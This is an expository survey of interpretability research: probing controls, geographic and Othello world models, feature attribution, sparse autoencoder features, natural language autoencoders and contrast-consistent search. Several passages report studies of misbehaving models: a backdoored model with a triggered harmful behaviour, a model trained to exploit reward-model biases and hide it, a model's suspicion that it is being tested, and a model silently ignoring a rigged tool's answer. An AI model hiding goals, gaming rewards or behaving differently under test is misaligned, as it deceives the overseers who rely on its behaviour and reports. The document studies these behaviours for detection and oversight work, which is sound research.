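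A control is most useful when it targets a suspected shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied internal states from runs in which a model wrote out its reasoning into runs in which it answered directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. To rule this out, one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their shuffled counterparts, with an average gain in AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

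A probe may be very accurate for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of its labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that was set off by a trigger in the prompt. They computed a direction from the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction separated triggered from ordinary cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two kinds of case lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The direction would be useful for detecting triggered cases, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it represents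 danger.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known probing study of geography, though the models it used, Meta's Llama-2, are now several generations out of date. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through the models, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes on them to predict a latitude and longitude or a date. The table gives the scores for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the probe's predictions account for, with 1 meaning all of it.

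| Names | Number | Label | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 |

Larger models scored higher, and more powerful probes barely improved on linear ones. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

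Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a network could produce these results without representing positions at all. Suppose it has a separate direction u for each country, and that u · z is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. If the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, a probe could set

w = (latitude of France) × u_France + (latitude of Japan) × u_Japan + …

and w · z would then give every place the latitude of its country. Plotted on a page, the predictions would look like a rough map of the world, but the network would contain only a list of countries. The map would be in the probe, which got it from the labels.

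Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with all the places in one country left out, then used the probes to predict where those places were. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the correct location, so 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error for a place rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when its country was left out. For New York, where they left out whole boroughs, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours. They accepted that a hierarchy of larger and smaller regions might explain the result instead.

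### Was the map already in the text?

People mention Lyon alongside Grenoble more often than alongside Osaka, so someone could make a rough map just by counting how often place names occur near each other. Researchers had recovered geography from language in this way by 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But one of the studies they cite, by Louwerse and Benesh in 2012, found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, so decoding a map from text is not enough to show that the place exists.

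Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss the Llama-2 study in connection with their requirement that no comparably simple function can read a "learned" world model straight off the inputs. If f1 is the part of the network that turns inputs into activations and the probe g is linear, there must be no linear function h such that

h(x) = g(f1(x)) for every input x.

If a function can recover the map from the data as simply as a probe recovers it from the activations, we learn nothing about what the network did by finding the map in the activations. Word counts contain rough linear models of many things, including geography and the relation between countries and capitals, so showing that Llama-2 had learned its map would take more work.

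The result depends on what one counts as the input. When the network processes the name "Grenoble", it receives a few tokens and no word counts, and no simple function of those tokens gives the latitude of a town the probe hasn't seen. So the network must have contributed something, if only by storing what it had read. The objection is about the training text as a whole. To answer it, one could summarise the counts for the same 39,585 places in vectors, train the same kind of probe on them, and compare the scores. The vectors would have to be fairly short because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, a list of raw counts is so long that some linear function of it will almost certainly fit any modest set of labels.

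They also suggest replacing f1 with a random function and training a new probe on its output. If that probe fails, the original probe's success probably depends partly on what f1 computes. Passing both tests would not establish that Llama-2's map is of the Earth, since a network could learn a map of Middle-earth in the same way.

### Changing the board in Othello

Experiments on the board game Othello deal with both problems better, because the experimenters know every fact about the game and can check whether the network uses what a probe finds. Two players, one with black discs and the other with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to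 tell its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and they didn't tell it the rules or that there was a board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, had an error rate of 0.02% on the standard test games, so the model hadn't simply memorised the games.

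They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of the squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, although on the untrained network it did little better than the linear probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend this comparison with a random network as a control, and the Othello result passes it easily.

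Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The network encodes colours relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn. Earlier linear probes scored poorly because the experimenters had labelled the board from a spectator's point of view, so their scores reflected the choice of labels as much as the network.

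An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. For example, a layer's activations might have two parts, z = (z₁, z₂), where z₁ encodes the board state perfectly but every later layer reads only z₂. A probe trained on z would decode the board state, but deleting z₁ wouldn't change the network's output.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore changed the activations. To turn the disc on square E6 from white to black, they defined a loss L that was small when the probe reported the board with a black disc on E6, and repeatedly applied

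z ← z − α ∂L/∂z,

where α is the size of each step. Training a probe adjusts the probe to fit the activations, whereas this procedure keeps the probe fixed and adjusts the activations until it reports the altered board. They had to repeat the change at several layers in a row, because after a change at only one layer the next would restore the original colour.

The altered board allows different moves from the real one. If it allows N moves, the errors are the illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions that could occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

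This is good evidence that the network uses the decoded state to choose moves. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can change several things at once or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route. But a random disturbance would probably make the predictions worse, and it would be very unlikely to make them legal on one particular board that had never existed. The result doesn't show that the board explains everything the network does, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite later investigations which found that Othello-GPT also relies on a variety of brittle rules of thumb.

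### Removing what a probe finds

For most properties nobody can write down an altered world and list its consequences so exactly. A common alternative is to remove the information that a probe has found and see whether the model gets worse at its task. For a single direction w, one replaces z with

z′ = z − ((w · z) / (w · w)) w.

Removing the component of a representation z along the probe direction w gives z′, with w · z′ = 0 for every input, so the original probe can no longer distinguish between cases. If the network's performance falls, it probably relied on something along that direction. Unchanged performance shows very little, because the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

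*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot show whether a network needs the information. As the title suggests, one can train a new probe after the removal to check whether the property is still there. The paper's probes passed control tasks almost perfectly. On parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones), they were at least 99.97% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on shuffled ones. Even probes this selective do not settle whether the network uses the property.

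Researchers can repeatedly train a linear probe and remove the direction it finds until no linear probe succeeds, but this may also remove other information. Most passages about Paris are also about France, so removing everything that predicts "Paris" will damage information about France. If the model then makes mistakes, researchers can't tell whether the lost information about Paris or about France caused them.

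### Harding's three criteria

These difficulties led the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to ask what someone would have to show before saying that a network represents a property. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests three criteria, drawn from views that are common among philosophers of cognitive science:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
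- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for the activations to represent the property wrongly.

Probes can establish the first. If Y is the label and Z the activations, the information they share is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Y | Z). If the labels are evenly split, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. A high loss proves nothing, since a better probe might have a lower one. On theories that equate representing with carrying information, this is already a strong result. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses Othello-GPT as its main example, concludes that on such theories nothing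 in particular prevents language models from representing the world.

Whether the model uses the information is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read it. Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged. The second condition is hard to meet. In "The man with the children waves at us", the choice of "waves" over "wave" depends on which noun is the subject and whether that noun is singular. Removing the information about number may also disturb the information about the subject, and then the experimenter can't tell which of the two the model was using. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that the method of repeated removal fails this test.

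The third criterion matters because a probe can be accurate even when the system it reads is mistaken. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that swap left and right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so a probe trained on them would learn to swap the sides back and locate a cup correctly. Her mistake shows when she reaches for the cup on the wrong side. For the same reason, Harding looks at how the rest of the system treats an activation. In one of her invented examples, a model wrongly calls "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the activation so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun should correct the answer.

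Not everyone accepts this list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general, and it leaves out the third criterion, misrepresentation, on the grounds that it explains nothing on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for its own purposes. But anyone asking what a state refers to has a reason to keep it, because a state that can never be wrong raises Fodor's disjunction problem again.

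| Criterion | Llama-2 | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Strong for countries and dates, weak within New York | Strong: a probe reads 98.3% of squares correctly |
| Use | Some direct evidence, mainly for dates | Strong: predicted moves follow the altered board |
| Misrepresentation | Not shown | Shown, but with errors the experimenters created |

The evidence for dates comes from a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model, whose activation rises with the release date of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts that named a work and ended with "was written in 19", fixed the neuron at different values, and found that this could change the decade the model predicted. This shows that the model uses that neuron, but not that it uses the map the probes found.

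In the Othello experiment, the altered state does not match the game in the network's input, and it leads the network to predict moves that may be illegal in that game. That is what misrepresentation requires, but errors that nobody had planted would be more convincing. A version of the network trained on championship games would be a good place to look for them, because its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. If those illegal moves were usually legal on the board decoded by the probe, the network would be predicting moves that fit a position it had represented incorrectly.

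### The world, the text or the rules

Harding defines representation relative to a task and sets aside how a model's states could refer to things outside its input. A state can meet her criteria by representing a property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular. So even if both networks passed every test, their states might stand for something in the text rather than for things in the world.

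In Othello, the network's internal state might stand for the current board or for the list of moves so far. A probe can't easily separate these, since the moves and the rules together determine the board. The 1,000 impossible positions partly separate them. No sequence of legal moves leads to such a position, so the altered state can't stand for a legal sequence, yet the network still predicted moves that would be legal there. Another test would be to swap the relevant activations between two different sequences that lead to the same board. If the predictions didn't change, the network would be tracking the board rather than the moves that produced it.

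The network might be tracking only which moves the rules now allow, rather than the board itself. One test is whether probes can distinguish boards that allow the same moves but have different discs on them. *MetaOthello* (2026) introduces a more powerful test by varying the rules so that the same moves produce different boards. A network can respond to this only if its input or training indicates which rules apply. If the decoded board changed with the rules while the moves played stayed the same, the network's internal state could not be merely a record of the moves played.

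A good result on all of these tests would show that the state tracks positions in a game with the structure of Othello. It wouldn't connect the state to a physical board, and the 20 million random games involved no such board. It also wouldn't settle which square is which. Reflecting the board across either diagonal or turning it halfway round leaves the starting position unchanged and turns legal games into legal games. Someone who knew only that the network's 60 words stood for squares would therefore have four equally good ways to match them to the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues knew which was right because they had numbered the squares themselves.

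The Llama-2 map has more possible interpretations. The state for Grenoble might stand for the town's position, the country it is in, or the words that tend to appear near its name. An experimenter could separate position from word patterns with an invented town. One prompt would include "Velmont lies north of Lyon" and another "Lyon lies north of Velmont", and both would mention Velmont again at the end, where the probe would read its latitude. Since the two prompts contain the same words, a consistently higher decoded latitude after the first, across many such pairs, would show that the state responds to the town's stated position and not just to which words the prompt contains.

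That would still leave open whether the activation stands for the real position or the position people write about. If everyone had copied an early chart that put an island 200 kilometres too far west, the probe would presumably find the island in the wrong place in either case. The test Williams proposed for capitals would help here too. The experimenter could shift the activation to the island's true position and see whether the model does better or worse at its task, but she would need to know where the island is and what task the model was trained to do.

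## What feature attribution and feature labels show

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property in advance, such as the latitude of an island. Other methods can point her to something she had not thought of. Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the parts of the input, so it may reveal that a diagnosis depended on an unexpected corner of a scan. Automatic labelling starts inside the network, where a program finds directions in the activations and a person or a language model then gives each one a name. (In the established term "feature attribution", a "feature" is a part of the input, such as a word or a pixel. Everywhere else here, a feature is something inside the network.)

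### Dividing the credit for an output

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a model, a researcher chooses a baseline input to compare with the real one. She switches the parts of the input from their baseline values to their real values, one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The change from switching a part may depend on the order, so she averages that part's changes over every possible order.

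Suppose the model computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂,

the real input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 0 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 3 at (1, 1).

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ switched first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| x₂ switched first | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The credits add up to 3, the difference between the real output and the baseline output. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, x₂ has the same value in both inputs and gets no credit, so x₁ gets all 3. Both divisions are valid. A researcher who uses (0, 0) is asking why the output differs from what it would be if both parts were absent, while one who uses (0, 1) takes x₂ as given. The researcher has to choose the comparison because f doesn't determine it.

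Suppose the model reads medical scans. The output is a risk score, and x₁ is 1 if a certain patch of the scan is bright. The patch gets 2.5 of the 3 points. Two hospitals use the model. Bright patches of this kind are tumours at one hospital, and at the other they are marks that technicians tend to put beside tumours. If a scan from each hospital has the same pixel values, the Shapley values are also the same, because they depend only on f, the input and the baseline.

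A doctor who looks at the patch may well recognise a tumour, but she would be using her own knowledge of tumours. To find out whether the model responds to tumours or to the marks, the hospital would need scans that show one without the other, such as scans of healthy patients with marks. It would also need another way to establish that those patients were healthy.

### Tests of attribution methods

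An attribution can also be a poor guide to the model itself. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which shade each pixel of a picture according to its supposed influence on the output. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that hardly changes cannot reveal much about what the network has learned. Some popular methods failed this test because their maps still traced the object's outline, as a simple edge detector would. People had found these maps convincing because they expected the network to use the outline.

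Blair Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that the difficulty goes beyond a few bad methods. They studied methods, including Shapley methods, that meet two conditions. The credits must add up to the change in output, and the credits for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the credits for each. They showed that, for sufficiently flexible kinds of model, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model would behave if the input changed slightly.

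A second function makes it easier to see why:

g(x₁, x₂) = 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − x₂².

The function g also outputs 3 at (1, 1), and with the baseline (0, 0) that output also divides into 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. But raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 increases f to 3.1 and lowers g to 2.94. The positive credit for x₂ therefore doesn't show whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the output, because the calculation used only the values 0 and 1. Running the model at x₂ = 1.1 does show this. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that once a researcher has stated her question exactly, running the model many times can work better than an elaborate attribution method.

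Researchers kept using attribution despite these disputes, and according to Barez and colleagues, similar arguments came up again over whether a language model's attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, explains its outputs. Researchers have also applied attribution inside the network, where an attribution graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492, and it answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The graph gave more weight to a feature labelled "ends in 91", which was active before the tool ran, than to an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result.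 This explanation is more informative than a shaded picture, but it relies on correct feature labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by using directions that are almost perpendicular, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The procedure has four steps:

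1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations h at one layer.
2. For each feature i, compute a strength aᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · h + cᵢ), which is never negative and is usually zero.
3. Reconstruct the activations as ĥ = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i.
4. Adjust u, c, v and b to make |h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁|v₁| + a₂|v₂| + …) as small as possible on average.

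The first term in step 4 is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct every activation from thousands of features, and probably none of them would match anything a person could name.

The largest of the three had 33,554,432 features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it.

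An autoencoder is trained without labels, and people name its numbered features afterwards. Which features it produces may depend partly on the autoencoder. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that only 7 of 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest autoencoder had related versions among those listed for the largest. One commenter replied that the published lists were probably incomplete and that searching the full set would turn up more. That may be right, but until someone does that search, it is risky to treat such a list as an inventory of what the model represents.

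### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature 31,164,353 of the largest autoencoder became famous as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues ranked passages by how strongly they activated each feature and looked at the top 20. The examples they printed for this feature all mention the bridge by name, including one that appears to be about a different bridge, which people often compare to the Golden Gate because of its colour. According to Anthropic, the feature also responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It responds to photographs of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. So the feature does not simply detect a string of English letters, which was one of the two readings left open for the Paris direction.

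A list of top examples shows only what those examples have in common (Mill's method of agreement), so Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the Golden Gate Bridge was present whenever the feature was active. They wrote a scale for how well a passage fits a proposed label and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, use it to rate about 1,000 passages. Passages with strong activations fitted the label well, but the feature also activated more weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

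*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most activations are weak. By Anthropic's own ratings, the median passage that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which names water for something it does only in extreme cases. A commenter answered that strength matters, because removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones.

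A label can fit a small share of the tokens on which a feature is active and still fit more than half of the feature's total activation. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 10 on the 50 that concern the bridge and 0.5 on the other 950. The bridge label then fits 5% of the tokens but just over half of the total activation (500 out of 975). Whether it is a good label depends on what the rest of the network does with the weak activations, which a list of passages cannot show.

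Changing the feature's strength gives some evidence of what the network does with it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when researchers turned the feature up to about ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes about. Because the setting was so high, the experiment is better evidence about strong activations than about the faint ones that similar bridges produce.

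Those faint responses have several possible interpretations. The feature might stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and respond to other bridges by mistake. It might stand for famous landmarks, with this one as the clearest example. Or its strength might measure how closely something resembles the Golden Gate Bridge, so a weak response to another suspension bridge would be accurate. The same activations are an error on the first interpretation and correct on the other two. This is Fodor's disjunction problem in a real network, and more examples of the same kind would not solve it. A researcher could make some progress by testing how the responses affect the model's answers. If a faint response to another bridge led the model to place that bridge in San Francisco, and reducing the response corrected the answer, the response would look like a mistake.

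### Labels that also fit random networks

Nobody can name millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. A model receives passages with the active tokens marked and proposes a label. Anthropic's automated procedure used Claude for this, and to test the label, Claude then had to predict activations from it alone. In fuzzing, a test that takes less compute, a model sees a label and some passages with marked tokens, and judges which passages have marks on tokens that activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI described a much more demanding test, in which a language model would estimate how active each feature should be from its label and feed those estimates back into the network. If every label were good enough, this would have little effect on the network's behaviour.

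Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied Adebayo's random-weights test to these labels. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they used the trained models but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that "bridge" was a different input each time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote the labels and took the fuzzing test for 100 features from each autoencoder.

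| Network | Label scores | Range of tokens that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Widens in later layers |
| Random weights | Often close to the trained network's | Narrow, and does not widen |
| Trained, with new random vectors for every token | Near chance | Wide throughout |

The trained and random networks were easier to tell apart when the models were small. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the two networks' scores overlapped.

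The result is less mysterious than it sounds. In most of the random networks, a given token always enters as the same vector, so a feature that responds to the token "bridge" can exist even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, in the sense that any passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. Multiplying by random weights preserves this. If an activation is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂, then

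Wh = a₁(Wv₁) + a₂(Wv₂),

which has the same strengths along new directions. An autoencoder could recover them from Wh about as easily as from h. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

The finding means that good average label scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. The labels may still be correct, since a label such as "the word 'bridge'" can accurately describe a random network's feature. The finding also does not show that features of trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim this. The trained networks' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which the label scores did not reflect. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random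 ones.

The Golden Gate feature activates similarly on the bridge's Greek name and a photograph of it, which a feature in a random network would be very unlikely to do. Random weights could easily produce a feature for the token "Golden", but that would only require a response to one token. Turning up the Golden Gate feature also makes the model write about the bridge. This test would fail in a random network because it cannot produce coherent text.

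On the selection theories of reference, features in a random network can also have accurate labels without referring to anything, because no state of an untrained network refers. The labels can still earn high scores, since the tests only compare a label with the tokens that activate a feature. Even someone who rejects those theories would hesitate to say that a feature in a random network refers to a bridge in California just because it activates on the word "bridge".

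### Turning activations into sentences

A label normally names a single concept, which leaves out what the model represents about it. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and the list of active concepts would be the same. The Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at a middle layer affect later output, has a similar limit because it reads out separate words. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that reads out words more reliably, but it still doesn't read out sentences.

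Anthropic has already used a tool that produces whole sentences to audit new models before release. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

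Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The score is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means the text was no help and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

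At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both parts on these descriptions. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbaliser for texts that led to better reconstructions.

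The score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "Paris" and "Lyon", and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing. If T is the swap, the new text is T(z) and the new reconstructor computes R(T(T(z))), which equals R(z). The reconstructions and the score would stay the same, although every sentence about Paris would now be about Lyon. This is Putnam's permutation argument applied to a training objective. The real system avoids such codes mainly because both parts start out using words as people do, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from that usage. In early runs without the initial training on descriptions, some texts became garbled even as the scores rose.

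The finished system showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly. But the texts often contained false statements, even about the passage the model had just read, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly level while the scores improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

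Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score partly reflects truth. But deleting a false statement related to the passage did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. For example, a wrong detail from the right dynasty can help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. The effects were also noisy, so the score is a weak test of any single sentence.

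The tool has nevertheless led to discoveries the researchers could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began to reply. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

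Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Since they could not observe its beliefs directly, they compared situations in which suspicion ought to be more or less likely. The texts mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's replies never expressed suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. This is reasonable evidence that the texts track something about testing, although the researchers warn that the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects it.

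A text description of a model's activations can accurately report what the model has learned even when what it learned is false. Researchers had previously trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases in the reward models developers use to train chatbots. They then taught it to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder for this model on ordinary text, without any of those documents. Its descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was only "What is your hidden goal?", and automated investigators used such clues to work out why the model behaved as it did. These references accurately reflected what the model had absorbed, but an interpreter who had only the activations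 and their descriptions could not have told the invented study from a real one.

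## Whether a model's internal states can show that a claim is true

The interpreter who could not tell the invented Oxford study from a real one lacked a fact about the world. Truth depends on such facts more directly than most of what researchers look for inside networks. The sentence "The Louvre is in Lyon" is about the Louvre whether or not it is true, but it is false because the Louvre is in Paris. Researchers who train a probe for truth normally supply such facts themselves by labelling sentences they have checked. If a method could separate true sentences from false ones using activations alone, it would seem to reveal facts about the world outside the network.

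### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed such a method, which they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. Burns and colleagues thought that few other features of a network would behave this way. Their procedure has four steps:

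1. Write each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the last word.
4. Train a probe that outputs p for the "Yes" version and q for the "No" version, making the average of this loss as small as possible:

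(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when p and q add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, but the second term would then be 0.25. The loss is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS got 71.2% of answers right. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards particular responses, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This looked like evidence that the model's internal states encoded correct answers that it did not give. However, they noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.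 They suggested that researchers might not need an external source of ground truth.

If a probe has zero loss, swapping all its 1s and 0s leaves the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't determine which output means "true". To score the method, Burns and colleagues compared both labellings with the correct answers and kept the more accurate one, so accuracy could never fall below 50%. They proposed that conjunctions could in principle show which labelling is right, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A alone.

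### Other properties with zero loss

Suppose a passage introduces Alice, who thinks the Louvre is in Lyon, and the two statements to classify are "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is not in Paris".

| What the probe detects | p | q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0 |
| Alice would call the statement true | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0 |
| The statement mentions the Louvre | 1 | 1 | (1 − 0)² + 1² = 2 |

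The third property doesn't flip when a claim is negated, so the loss excludes it. Alice's opinion does flip, as would the opinion of anyone who is consistent and has made up their mind.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any assignment h of 0 or 1 to each question, even a random one, a probe with p = h and q = 1 − h has zero loss. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any CCS probe has a counterpart with the same loss that classifies the questions in any chosen way. These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a simple probe could produce these outputs from real activations or that training would find one.

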